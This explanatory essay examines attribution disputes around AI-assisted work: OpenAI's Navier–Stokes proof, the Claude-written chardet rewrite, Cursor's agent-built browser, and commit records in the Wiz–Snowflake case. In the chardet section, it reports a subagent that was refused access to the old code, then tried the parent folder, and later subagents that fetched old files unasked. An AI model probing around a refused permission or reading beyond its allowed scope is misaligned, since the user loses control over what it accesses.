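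If true, this rules out the prompts Buckmaster wrote around the breakthrough of 15 August. It doesn't cover Alpöge's prompts or anything from before early July, though the pair had worked together for about a year. Their earlier work included a blowup with a smooth force for fluid in a porous material, but Buckmaster doesn't say exactly when they obtained it. The quoted statement doesn't explain the two-month limit, which may reflect a delay between collecting conversations and training on them, or a change in Buckmaster's account.

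Buckmaster read OpenAI's dates differently. He wrote that by saying the new model's training began on 28 August, the company was admitting that it had used training data from after the pair's discovery. That doesn't follow, because companies can train a new model on data they collected long before. The model could still have been exposed to the pair's work, but the start date doesn't show that it was.

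The agents are unlikely to have simply recalled the proof, because they used about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and proved a theorem that, as far as anyone has said, the pair didn't have. A smaller influence is harder to rule out. Few people were writing about smooth forcing, so even a handful of conversations could have made the model more likely to try one construction first.

Buckmaster says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the data. "I am not accusing anyone of anything," he wrote. He has called for an independent investigation. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) found no proof as of 13 September that the pair's private work had trained the model.

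### The rumour

By OpenAI's account, the pair's work influenced its effort through the rumour. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and was "curious if ours could do it too". OpenAI also cites the new model's jump in ability as a reason for the attempt, so it might have tried the Millennium problems a few weeks later anyway. But the rumour determined when it started, and a few more weeks could have given the pair time to write up their results properly and perhaps extend them to Navier–Stokes.

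It is less clear how much mathematics the rumour contained. The public versions were badly wrong. One viral post predicted that Anthropic would announce Claude's solution of Navier–Stokes. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at Epoch AI, tried to trace the story and found that none of the OpenAI staff spreading it could name a source outside the company. He later heard that in the original version, Claude had proved both Navier–Stokes and the Hodge conjecture true. For Navier–Stokes, this would presumably mean that flows always stay smooth, the opposite of what OpenAI proved. A company that knew only this version would have had no reason to favour forcing.

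Buckmaster suspected that more had leaked. Alpöge had received tips that information about their progress had reached OpenAI. Most experts leave the outside force out when they write down the problem, as Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explains, so when Buckmaster heard on the call that OpenAI's result was "forced", he took it as "a bright red flag". Kevin Bryan, a strategy professor at the University of Toronto, called the suggestion about training unfair, but he also wrote that OpenAI had pursued a path partly because of rumours about a strategy. His quoted post gives no source for that claim.

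OpenAI has a plausible innocent explanation. It says it gave versions A and B of the official problem to some groups of agents and versions C and D to others. The groups given C and D would have had forcing in their instructions from the start. The dated prompts would show whether OpenAI assigned all four versions at the beginning or shifted towards C and D after hearing more. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts.

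The pair were also in touch with OpenAI while the agents were running. Bubeck says that Alpöge contacted an OpenAI employee, unprompted, that Wednesday. Buckmaster sent an email on 3 September to correct the rumour and say that results were coming soon, but he says it did not name the equations or the method. OpenAI's post omits this email and describes only the company contacting the pair after finishing its proof.

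Even a rumour that doesn't reveal the method is valuable. Suppose a company would gain $100 million in publicity from solving a famous problem, and an attempt costs $15 million. At a 5% chance of success, the attempt isn't worth making. If a credible rumour that someone has solved the problem with similar tools raises the chance to 50%, the attempt becomes worthwhile. OpenAI's effort was on this scale. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

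Willison, a software developer, compares this to computer security, where a rumour of an unpatched bug can now be enough to make someone set agents looking for it. The mathematician Terence Tao expects researchers to respond by no longer sharing promising directions. Baker made the same point about the seminar listener who claims a speaker's result. Unlike that listener, who has heard the unfinished argument, a company with enough computing power may only need to know that it exists.

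A company cannot cite a rumour as it would a theorem, but it can disclose the rumour, as OpenAI did. Without that disclosure, readers might have thought that OpenAI chose its target and timing independently of the pair.

### The published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa

The influence of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa is the best documented, and nobody disputes it. Buckmaster wrote that the idea for the pair's approach came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on the two men's work. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story.

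Their papers also offer an answer to Buckmaster's main reason for suspicion. He argued that nobody arrives at forcing in a few days just by giving a model the problem statement. But 10,000 agents running for 88 hours would do 880,000 hours of work, or about a century, and these agents could search the literature. A search on that scale could well find an approach that few people were using but that had already produced partial solutions.

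The two teams also used related models. Buckmaster and Alpöge worked with Claude and with Codex, mainly running GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI used a later model of its own. Two groups that give similar models the same question and papers may get similar proofs without seeing each other's work. Something like this may have happened in August, when Shuoxing Zhou, working partly with Sol, found a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture at about the same time as OpenAI's Astra. Similar proofs are therefore weaker evidence of copying here than they would be if two mathematicians had worked by hand.

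An experiment could estimate how much weaker. Sol was already in use before 15 August, so its original training can't have included the pair's breakthrough. Someone could give Sol versions C and D and the published papers 100 times and count how often it proposes the construction that the two proofs share. If it does so in 40 runs, the resemblance needs no special explanation. If it never does, the result would be less informative, because OpenAI's newer model is much more capable than Sol.

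OpenAI's announcement names neither Córdoba nor Martínez-Zoroa. According to Popular AI, the 166-page proof does place the construction in a line of research that includes their work. It isn't clear whether the proof gave that credit from the start. One online reader complained that it had only 16 references when it first appeared, so OpenAI may have added some later. As with the sofic groups in August, the paper gave earlier mathematicians more credit than the far more widely read announcement did.

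### The authorship offers

The two sides disagree most about the calls of 6 September. Buckmaster describes two proposals, both of which he declined. In the first, the pair would publish their Euler result and OpenAI would publish Navier–Stokes the next day. In the second, Buckmaster alone would write the Navier–Stokes paper and acknowledge that an internal OpenAI model had solved the problem. He says that Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. When Buckmaster said he would go public, the reply was, "Why would you ruin your career?"

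Bubeck says his intentions were good, and a screenshot of his first message to Alpöge supports this. In the message, he offered to share everything, including the human prompts, and wrote that "all the academic accolades" should go to the pair. He says the later remark about Alpöge's employer concerned a rewrite of OpenAI's own proof, with Buckmaster as lead author, and that he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He says he "never ever" asked to take Alpöge's name off the pair's own results.

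Bubeck adds that the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models for their Euler proof, so he couldn't treat Alpöge as an independent academic. Buckmaster describes the collaboration as personal, with no involvement from either employer. Bubeck also says he faced "a litany of slander" and a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press. He apologised for the career remark, which he called an "extremely poor choice of words", and says he took it back immediately.

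Altman wrote that Bubeck and the rest of the team had "acted with integrity and generosity throughout". He said OpenAI had offered to let the pair publish first, to suggest that they receive the prize and to make Buckmaster lead author of a rewrite. Alpöge wasn't on the calls but says he overheard part of the conversation. He says the prize offer depended on removing him from the paper. He also wrote that he didn't care about authorship on that step and would have liked to collaborate. No independent inquiry has tested any of these accounts.

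Much of the conflict is about which paper Bubeck meant. By Buckmaster's own account, only the second proposal left Alpöge out, and it concerned the Navier–Stokes paper, as Bubeck says. Live Science reports that both proposals excluded Alpöge, but the first would not have changed the authorship of his work with Buckmaster. If Bubeck and Buckmaster were discussing only OpenAI's proof, the company wasn't trying to take Alpöge's name off a result he had produced. The request could still have pressured Buckmaster to accept sole credit for the final step of a project he had shared with Alpöge.

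The offer of lead authorship is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's objection in August to putting human names on AI-generated proofs. Buckmaster hadn't seen the proof, though he could fairly have been credited for writing a new exposition of it if the paper made clear that he hadn't discovered the result.

A smaller dispute concerned Bubeck's claim, in his first message, that the model had needed "very little human input". Buckmaster says he learned on the call that a whole team had worked on the problem and had started the model on easier problems. OpenAI's post later described much the same process. Bubeck replies that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. Both accounts can be true if people managed the search but contributed little of the mathematics.

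### What could settle the training question

The easiest check would be for the pair to publish which products and plans they used and whether they had opted out of training. If their accounts excluded training throughout, OpenAI did not train on their sessions in the ordinary way, provided that it followed its own rules. If their accounts allowed training at any point, OpenAI was free to train on at least some of their sessions, but that doesn't show that it did.

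The next step would be to search the training data. The pair could give an auditor some distinctive passages from their drafts, such as an unusual formula or the name of an auxiliary function, and the auditor could look for them in everything used to train the model. The search would take little computing compared with training, and the mathematics could still be matched if users' names had been removed. A match would prove that the model had been exposed to the work, but a failed search would be weaker evidence that it hadn't, because a company can also turn conversations into rewritten training examples, which might keep the idea but not the words. The main obstacle is that OpenAI would have to let an outsider search private data.

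*Checkpoints*, the copies of a model that developers save during training, could help establish dependence. OpenAI could take a checkpoint from before any of the pair's data could have entered training and give it the same problem. If that checkpoint already proposed the decisive construction, the later data probably wasn't needed. Repeating the full search would be expensive, since Navier–Stokes took 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens, about $6.5 million worth at Astra's prices. Testing only whether the checkpoint suggests the key step would be much cheaper. A failure would be hard to interpret, though, because an earlier checkpoint is usually worse at mathematics in general.

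Statistical tests look for signs that a model has trained on a particular text. They use the model's average surprise at each successive token,

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training on a text usually lowers L. An auditor could write 99 close paraphrases of one of the pair's drafts and compare all 100 versions. If the model had never seen the draft, and the paraphrases were equally natural, the original would have only a 1% chance of scoring lowest.

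The test takes little compute, but it requires access to the internal model's probabilities. It also often fails when a text appeared only once among trillions of tokens of training data. Language models wrote much of the pair's material, so an OpenAI model may assign high probability to text from Codex simply because a related model wrote it. The paraphrases would have to come from the same model that wrote the original text, or the test could give a false alarm.

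Retraining the model without the pair's data would be the most direct test of counterfactual dependence, equivalent to deleting Dana's reply. But it would cost as much as the original training, and one search with each model wouldn't be enough because results vary between runs. Ten searches with each would cost another $130 million at Astra's prices and could still miss a small effect. More realistically, the auditor could continue training two copies of an early checkpoint, one with the drafts and one without, and measure how often each proposes the key construction when given the published papers. This would show whether the drafts could have helped, but not whether they did in September.

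To make it easier to check later whether a model was trained on a draft, researchers can add a random sentence that exists nowhere else and keep a dated copy before putting the draft into a chatbot. If a later model assigns that sentence a much higher probability than other random sentences of the same kind, it was almost certainly trained on the draft or on something copied from it.

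## Software said to be built from scratch: the chardet rewrite and the Cursor browser

The evidence about the Navier–Stokes proof is on OpenAI's own computers. Two software disputes from early 2026 are easier to judge because both projects published their code and its history, and one also published transcripts of the agent's work. Dan Blanchard, who maintains the Python library chardet, had Claude rewrite it and released the rewrite under a new licence, arguing that the new version was an independent program. Cursor, the company that audited SWE-bench Pro, announced that its agents had built a web browser "from scratch".

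### The new licence for chardet

Chardet guesses a text's character encoding, meaning which bytes stand for which letters. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 by porting Mozilla C++ code to Python. He released it under the LGPL, a licence that lets anyone use and change the code but requires changed versions to keep the same terms. Pilgrim left the public internet in 2011, and Blanchard took over the project the next year. People now download the library more than 130 million times a month.

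The LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library. In 2021 Blanchard wrote that he would change the licence if he could, but that the project's origins made this impossible (Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*). On 2 March 2026 Blanchard released version 7.0.0, which Claude had written in five days from his design. It was more accurate and over 40 times faster, and its MIT licence lets companies use the code in closed-source products.

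Pilgrim reappeared two days later to object. Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, quotes Pilgrim's argument that the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the old code, so the new version had to stay under the LGPL. Pilgrim said that calling it a complete rewrite or using a "fancy code generator" made no difference. Blanchard admitted the exposure but said he could show by measurement that the new code was independent.

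### How code similarity tools work

A similarity tool first breaks a program into *tokens*, the smallest units of the language, such as keywords, names and brackets. It usually replaces every name with the same generic token, because renaming things is the easiest way to disguise a copy. Take this function, which adds up a list of prices:

```
def total(prices):
    s = 0
    for p in prices:
        s = s + p
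    return s
```

With N for any name and D for any number, and leaving out line breaks, it has 21 tokens:

`def N ( N ) : N = D for N in N : N = N + N return N`

Changing `total` to `add_up`, `prices` to `items` and `s` to `result` leaves these tokens exactly the same.

The tool then cuts the tokens into short overlapping runs. Runs of five give 17 here, starting with `def N ( N )` and `N ( N ) :`. A hash function turns each run into a number, and identical runs always get the same number. Suppose the numbers are:

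62, 35, 81, 14, 77, 50, 93, 28, 66, 41, 19, 88, 73, 57, 30, 95, 46

To save space, the tool keeps only some of the numbers, using a method called *winnowing*. It takes the smallest number from every group of four neighbouring numbers. The first four groups all give 14, and the whole list shrinks to 14, 28, 19 and 30, which form the function's fingerprint. Two programs that share at least eight consecutive tokens will always have at least one fingerprint number in common.

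The renamed copy has the same fingerprint, so the tool reports a complete match. But suppose someone restructures the function so that it calls itself:

```
def add_up(items):
    if not items:
        return 0
    return items[0] + add_up(items[1:])
```

This version returns the same sum. Only two of its five-token runs occur in the original, both from the first line, and their numbers (62 and 35) aren't in the original's fingerprint. The tool therefore finds no match, even though the person worked directly from the original.

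Blanchard used two tools, Copydetect and JPlag, which both ignore names. Copydetect uses winnowing, while JPlag looks directly for long shared runs of tokens and reports how much of the code they cover.

### What the chardet figures show

Blanchard compared each version of chardet with the next, and the first version with the latest. The most informative results are:

| Versions compared | JPlag average | JPlag maximum | Copydetect average |
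| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% | 93.75% |
| 2.3.0 and 3.0.0 | 36.51% | 44.49% | 71.78% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% | 67.35% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% | 3.30% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% | 0.00% |

The 0.04% average is less impressive than it looks because the two versions differ so much in size. JPlag measures the matching code against both versions together for its average, and against the smaller version for its maximum. Version 6.0.0 had about 293,000 lines, mostly generated data, and version 7.0.0 had about 4,000. Even if every token of version 7.0.0 had matched something in version 6.0.0, the average would have been only about 3% (0.04% × 100/1.30). The average between 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 was similarly low, although the 80.05% maximum shows reuse and Blanchard agrees that 6.0.0 was still a derivative of the old code.

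The better figure for version 7 is therefore the maximum of 1.30%. It comes from three matches with 47 tokens in total: a block of import statements, the setup of a command-line tool, and a list of language codes that JPlag matched to unrelated settings. Copydetect's closest match between two files was 59%, but the new file has only three lines. It also found about 10% overlap between the old and new files that define the main detector. Some of this is the public interface, which Blanchard kept so that existing programs would still work. The rest includes a way of counting zero bytes and a table of equivalent encodings, which he argues any encoding library would need.

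The figures are good evidence that version 7 doesn't contain large amounts of old code with new names. They are much weaker evidence that Claude didn't work from the old code, since the restructured function above would also score zero. Corbet gives the example of translating chardet into Lisp, another programming language. A similarity checker would find very little in common between the two versions, but most people would still call the translation derived from the original.

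Blanchard's comparison of the two designs is better evidence of independence. The old library ran dozens of detectors in parallel, each updating a confidence score as bytes arrived. Version 7 sends the text through twelve stages in sequence, each of which either settles the answer or narrows the candidates. A paraphrase of the old code would be unlikely to have this structure.

Blanchard also had Git search for copied lines. It found none from Pilgrim and attributed all 3,931 lines to Blanchard, although Claude had generated them.

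### Whether a model can do a clean-room rewrite

In a *clean-room* rewrite, one team studies the original program and describes what it does. A second team, which has never seen the original, writes a new program from the description. Compaq did this in 1982 to reproduce the IBM PC's BIOS, the built-in software that starts the computer. The second team couldn't copy code it had never seen, so any similarity had to come from the description, the task itself or chance.

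Blanchard modeled his process on this method, writing the specification himself and having Claude write the code, but he acknowledges that it was only an approximation. Claude's training had already included material about chardet. When he asked it to describe the old library from memory, it explained how the code checked whether bytes were valid in each encoding, including the design of the tables it used. It also left out several detectors and invented names for states that are plain numbers in the source. Blanchard takes these errors as a sign that Claude can't reliably reproduce the code. That inference is reasonable, but a clean room is also supposed to keep out knowledge of the internal design, and Claude could describe much of that design.

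The old code also entered the workspace. Blanchard started in an empty repository and told Claude not to look at the existing code. On the first day, a subagent that Claude had started for part of the task tried to list the old project's files. When Blanchard refused permission, the subagent tried the parent folder. Blanchard himself later asked Claude to read some old files, mainly to reuse data he had compiled.

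Two days after Claude finished the detection engine, subagents fetched two full files from version 6.0.0 to check how some old options behaved. Blanchard had not asked them to, and it was the largest exposure to the old code. One file was `universaldetector.py`, whose 567 lines include design patterns from Mozilla's code. Git attributes 510 of those lines to Blanchard and 32 to Pilgrim. Blanchard calls this "exactly the kind of exposure I was trying to avoid". It happened too late to shape the first version of the new engine, but it could have affected the compatibility code that Claude wrote next.

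In his first reply to Pilgrim, Blanchard wrote that Claude began with "no access to the old source tree". Willison then noticed in the published plan that Claude had consulted one old file, and Blanchard later published all the transcripts with a list of every exposure. Without the transcripts, outsiders would have had to rely on a statement that left out most of what Claude read.

Blanchard's role also differed from that of Compaq's first team. He knew the old code well, and he reviewed and revised every part of the new code. In a strict clean room, someone who knows the original doesn't correct the rewrite, because the corrections can bring back old solutions.

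A model could meet the clean-room condition only if its training data did not include the original code and the harness kept that code out of the workspace. It is almost impossible to show that a popular open-source library was absent from the training data, but easier for software published after training ended or private code that never leaked. A model may therefore be better suited to making a clean-room copy of a closed commercial product than of an open-source one.

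### Blanchard's defence and the objections

Blanchard's main defence is that a clean room is "a means to an end". He argues that the legal question is whether the new program contains protected material from the old one. Under a test from *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), US courts first set aside ideas, standard idioms and anything the task dictates, then compare what is left. He believes nothing protected would be left here. Willison quotes Richard Fontana, a co-author of the current LGPL, who saw no basis for requiring the rewrite to use the LGPL because nobody had identified any surviving protected material. Fontana added that he wouldn't have chosen the MIT licence himself. No court has yet ruled on an AI-assisted rewrite of this kind.

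The broader objection is that anyone could now have a model describe an open-source program, rebuild it from the description and drop the licence. Blanchard agrees the concern is legitimate but replies that programmers have reimplemented each other's software for decades and AI has only reduced the work involved. That reduction matters a great deal, though, because when a rewrite took months, most people found it easier to accept the LGPL's terms.

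He also kept the name chardet so that users would get the faster version automatically. Corbet thinks a new module with the same interface but a different name would have attracted much less criticism. The name was associated with two decades of other people's work and reputation, so the project had a reason to state clearly who had done what. chardet's README still credits Pilgrim, Mozilla and earlier maintainers, and explains that Blanchard rewrote the library using Claude. The project's changelog originally credited version 7.0.0 to "Dan Blanchard" and now credits it to "Dan Blanchard via Claude". A note in the changelog explains that he directed the design of changes credited this way, reviewed all the output and takes responsibility for it.

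The developers of a rival library, charset-normalizer, have a different complaint. They write in their README that two of their main ideas appeared in chardet 7 without acknowledgement. The first is to start by ruling out encodings that can't decode the text, and the second is to compare pairs of encodings "with the same algorithm and threshold". Blanchard's post doesn't address this complaint, but it describes three other detectors that also filter out invalid encodings, so the first idea could easily have arisen independently. An identical threshold could be better evidence of borrowing, like the arbitrary fractions in Cohn and Miller's sphere-packing paper, but only if the number is unusual, since many programmers would choose a round value such as 0.8.

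### Cursor's browser

On 14 January 2026, Cursor described an experiment in which hundreds of agents worked for close to a week on "building a web browser from scratch" and wrote over a million lines of code. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, posted that the browser "kind of works". The post had more than six million views, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). The project, FastRender, is written in Rust.

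A Rust project lists the outside components it uses in a file called `Cargo.toml`, so anyone can check a "from scratch" claim against it. Within days, critics on the discussion site Hacker News did so and found html5ever and cssparser, which come from Servo, a browser engine that Mozilla started. They also found rquickjs, which connects a program to the existing JavaScript engine QuickJS. A promotional post quoted in the discussion had presented HTML parsing and "a custom JS VM" (a JavaScript engine) as part of the from-scratch work.

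A comparison of the browser's parts shows that one commenter went too far in concluding that it was just Servo "with extra steps". The comparison draws on the dependency list and on explanations from users and from Wilson Lin, the Cursor engineer behind the project.

| Part | Existing components | Work by the agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HTML | html5ever | The model of the page that programs can change |
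| CSS styles | cssparser, Servo's selector matching | The rules that decide which style applies |
| Layout | Taffy, for grids and flexible boxes | Inline, block and table layout |
| Text and graphics | HarfBuzz, Skia | The text pipeline and painting systems |
| JavaScript | QuickJS | A separate engine, still unfinished |

A dependency list is limited evidence because a program may use only a small part of a listed component, or none of it. The list can also miss code copied into the repository. For example, FastRender's repository contained Taffy, which the agents modified. A critic would need to run a similarity tool on the code itself to find undeclared copies. Gregory Terzian, a Servo maintainer quoted on Hacker News, called the browser "a uniquely bad design" but thought it was neither copied nor just a set of connected dependencies.

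*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), by a programmer writing as embedding-shapes, reports that the latest version of the browser failed to compile, with 34 errors, and that none of the previous 100 commits compiled cleanly either. These results are much better evidence of whether the code works than GitHub's record of automated checks. That record showed only 247 successes in 160,469 runs, but a commenter explained that many of the runs had failed because the project had exceeded its spending limit.

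Lin replied on Hacker News that the system sometimes left the code incomplete, including when Cursor published its post, and that he had since uploaded a version that fixed the build. A later version compiled, and Willison ran the browser. But embedding-shapes suspected that people had made the final repairs, which would weaken Cursor's claim that the agents had worked alone.

In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin explains that the failed builds were partly a deliberate trade-off. At the peak, about 2,000 agents worked at once and made thousands of commits an hour. Requiring every commit to compile would have slowed them down, so Cursor accepted a steady rate of small errors. At that pace, 100 commits cover only a few minutes, so the failed check doesn't show that the browser never worked. Still, it shows that Cursor published its claim without a version that readers could easily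 test.

Lin also told Willison that the agents had chosen nearly all the dependencies and that he had never instructed them which parts to write themselves. One agent added QuickJS because it needed a JavaScript engine before the others had finished theirs. On Hacker News, Lin proposed a looser definition of "from scratch", under which a project may use any component that other major browsers use, such as HarfBuzz or Skia. This is a sensible standard for a browser, but html5ever and Taffy don't meet it, since Chrome, Firefox and Safari have their own code for those jobs. Lin began removing many of the dependencies. *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in April Cursor's chief operating officer still said the goal was to "build a browser from scratch".

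The code contained better credit for its sources than the announcement did. The agents imported html5ever, which left a public record that Servo's developers had written the parser. If the agents had reproduced it from memory, the dependency list would have omitted it and Servo's developers would have gone uncredited. Something like this may have happened to the creator of GoAWK, an interpreter for the AWK language. In the same Hacker News discussion, he complained that an AI-written rival copied freely from his program, though he posted no comparison of the code.

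embedding-shapes then built a browser with a single agent in three days. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that it has 20,000 lines and no outside Rust components, though it uses the operating system to draw images and text. This meets a much stricter definition of "from scratch" than FastRender did. But a model that has trained on open-source browsers could still reproduce parts of them, and a dependency list can't show that.

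### Attribution as a licence condition

Open-source licences can make credit an obligation. The MIT licence lets anyone copy the code, but the copyright notice and licence text must appear in "all copies or substantial portions of the Software". The LGPL also requires people to preserve notices. Blanchard later moved chardet 7 to 0BSD, a licence with no such requirement. If he is right that version 7 is independent, people who copy it don't have to name Pilgrim, Blanchard or anyone else. If Pilgrim is right, they still have to follow the LGPL.

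Models make these conditions harder to enforce because they can reproduce code without the notice that came with it. In 2022 anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, alleging that the coding tools GitHub Copilot and an earlier version of Codex sometimes produced nearly verbatim copies of the programmers' code without their names or licence terms. They sued partly under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids intentionally removing or altering copyright notices.

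The trial court dismissed that claim and in September 2024 allowed an immediate appeal, according to Venable's *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2024). On 16 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), Judge Eric Miller wrote that the tools don't remove notices from existing copies but "create new works that never contained that information". The court accepted, though, that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of harm to sue.

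The programmers also argued that the companies broke the law when handling the code used for training. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that the judges declined to consider this because the programmers hadn't raised it clearly enough earlier in the case. Two claims for breach of contract remain, so the case could still address what open-source licences require of AI coding tools.

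The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026), arguing that the programmers were trying to turn a narrow rule into a broad new source of liability. But the ruling removes one way for programmers who want credit to enforce it. A person who pastes a file and deliberately deletes its notice may break the law, but under the court's reasoning, a model that generates the same lines without the notice does not. An agent that opens a licensed file during a run and copies everything except the notice seems closer to the person who pastes the file. The ruling may not cover that case, because it concerned code that models generate after training.

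### Matching generated code to public repositories

A programmer who wants to follow the licence first needs to know where the generated code came from. Code-matching tools compare a new fragment with a huge collection of public code, whereas Blanchard compared two known programs. Such a tool can compute numerical fingerprints for the public code in advance and index the files where each one occurs. When a model writes a function, the tool fingerprints it, looks up the matches in the index and checks the most promising files in more detail.

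GitHub offers such a check for Copilot. Depending on the settings, Copilot can block suggestions that match public code or show the programmer the matching repositories and their licences. The programmer can then add the required notice or write something else. These tools ignore very short matches, because a simple loop like the one in `total` probably occurs in thousands of unrelated projects.

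The check is less useful when nobody is watching. Someone who accepts one suggestion at a time can read a warning, but FastRender's agents made thousands of commits an hour. A project like that would need to scan every commit automatically and block any containing a match until a person or another agent had dealt with the licence. The tool would still miss code that the model had restructured and code copied from private repositories or other sites.

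A match also doesn't identify the author. The same function may appear in forty repositories under several licences, and the oldest copy in the index isn't necessarily the original. Pilgrim deleted his chardet repository in 2011, and other people republished the code, so a search of GitHub today could easily find one of their copies first.

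## Commit records: finding out who wrote a change

A project's commit history attaches a name to every change, so it seems a better place to look for an author than a search of public code. In August 2026 the security company Wiz relied on such a name and wrongly announced that GitHub's Copilot Autofix, an AI tool, had written a serious flaw into a public repository belonging to the data company Snowflake. Wiz withdrew the claim the same evening.

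### The flaw in Snowflake's repository

The flaw was in a GitHub workflow, a script that ran automatically whenever anyone opened an issue. The script pasted the issue's title straight into a shell command, so a title with a quotation mark in the right place could end that command and start another. An older version had handled titles safely, but a pull request merged on 18 June 2026 removed the protection. Five days later, Wiz's own AI agent found the flaw and used it to get into Snowflake's internal bug tracker. Snowflake fixed the flaw that day.

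When Wiz published its findings on 17 August, it noted that the commit on the repository's main branch listed "Copilot Autofix powered by AI" among its co-authors. Most coverage repeated the claim that an AI had written the flaw. The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* reports that The Hacker News, a security news site, then read the separate commits in the pull request and found that Copilot's had changed a different file. The faulty lines came from a commit dated 25 August 2025, which GitHub attributes to a named Snowflake engineer.

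Wiz had been misled by a *squash merge*, which replaces all the commits in a pull request with one. Suppose an engineer changes files A and B in two commits, and Copilot repairs file C in a third. The squash combines all three changes into one commit and keeps the co-author line from the third, so Copilot's name is now attached to A and B as well. The co-author line correctly shows that Copilot took part in the pull request, but not which code it wrote. GitHub's blame view can't show this either, because it now traces every changed line to the combined commit.

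| Record | Who relied on it | What it showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combined commit on the main branch | Wiz, at first | Copilot Autofix was one of several co-authors |
| Separate commits in the pull request | The Hacker News | The faulty lines were under an engineer's name, and Copilot's fix was in another file |
| GitHub's internal review | GitHub | According to GitHub, a human wrote the contributions that led to the flaw |
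| Results of an automatic security scan | Wiz, after its correction | According to Wiz, the scan processed the faulty file and raised no alarm |

The second record is much better than the first, but it doesn't show that the engineer typed the lines. Wiz (2026) now writes that it is "unclear whether the code-change was AI-assisted". GitHub can search the logs of its own products, but it would normally have no record of another company's agent running on the engineer's laptop.

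Wiz and GitHub still disagree about whether GitHub's AI checked the faulty code. Wiz says Copilot examined the change and passed it, while GitHub says Copilot Autofix never reviewed it. The Next Web concludes that the two statements can't both be true and that only GitHub's logs would settle the dispute. However, much of the disagreement may come from treating two products as one. GitHub's *Now available for free on all public repositories* (2024) explains that Autofix suggests repairs for problems found by a separate scanner, CodeQL. If CodeQL scanned the file and raised no alarm, Autofix had nothing to repair, so Wiz would be right that the change passed a scan and GitHub would be right that Autofix never reviewed it.

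The confusion has already spread to a public database of AI incidents, where the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agent Exploits Vulnerability Missed by GitHub Copilot in Snowflake Repository* (2026) states that Autofix failed to detect the flaw. Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, rightly cautioned in ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw* that "just looking at co-authors of the PR is not enough."

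### What a commit stores

A Git commit contains a snapshot of the project's files, a pointer to the commit before it, a message, and two names with email addresses and dates. The *author* is supposed to be the person who wrote the change and the *committer* the person who recorded it. They differ when, for example, a maintainer applies a patch that someone else sent by email. A commit may also carry a cryptographic signature. Git calculates the commit's ID from all of this, so correcting either name or fixing a typo in the message creates a new commit with a new ID.

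Git doesn't check the names on a commit. According to GitHub's *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (2026), they are "just strings that the pushing client supplies", so anyone who can upload to a repository can enter any name. GitHub knows which account uploaded, or *pushed*, a commit, because users must log in. In October 2026 it began to store that identity permanently with each commit for some business customers. A project in the trial can also reject a push if the committer's email address doesn't belong to the account that pushed it.

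This protects against an intruder who forges a maintainer's name, but is less useful against an agent working with its user's permission. Suppose that an engineer at the company in the calendar example ran the agent on their own computer, under their own account:

| Record | Who or what sets it | What it proves about the fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Author and committer | The program that makes the commit | Nothing, since either can be any name |
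| Message | Whoever writes it, including the agent | Only what the writer chose to put there |
| Signature | Whoever has access to the private key | The engineer or a program using their key approved exactly this commit |
| Pusher | GitHub, from the login | Someone or something uploaded it with the engineer's account |

All these records can be accurate even if the engineer never looked at the code. They identify who is answerable for the change, so a reader who wants to know who wrote it has to rely on the commit message.

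### Co-authored-by, Assisted-by and the case against them

Programmers usually record an agent's involvement in a *trailer*, a line at the end of the commit message that consists of a label, a colon and a value. GitHub displays the account named in a `Co-authored-by` trailer beside the author's. Claude Code and GitHub's agent have both added this trailer by default. A newer trailer, `Assisted-by`, describes the agent as a tool. Budgie, a desktop environment for Linux, reserves `Co-authored-by` for people and uses `Assisted-by` for substantial work by AI tools.

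Budgie's rule came up in a social media thread started by hughsie, a developer who wanted to credit an AI reviewer in a commit. Another developer, ebassi, asked him not to. He called such trailers "free advertising" in a place nobody can change later. He also said they don't help anyone reproduce the work, because a model may give a different answer next time even if the version is the same. He would disclose the tool in the pull request, where the reviewers need to know. When hughsie replied that he hadn't written the patch and wasn't sure he was its author, ebassi answered that reviewing it made him the author.

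The point about reproduction is correct, but projects record human authors too, even though nobody can rerun them. A trailer is more useful for finding commits later. If a model turns out to make a particular kind of mistake, a maintainer can search the history for its name and check those commits first. ebassi himself mentions a similar use, finding AI-assisted commits that need to be reverted years later. The trailer also stays with the code when someone copies the repository to another site, while a pull request's description stays on GitHub.

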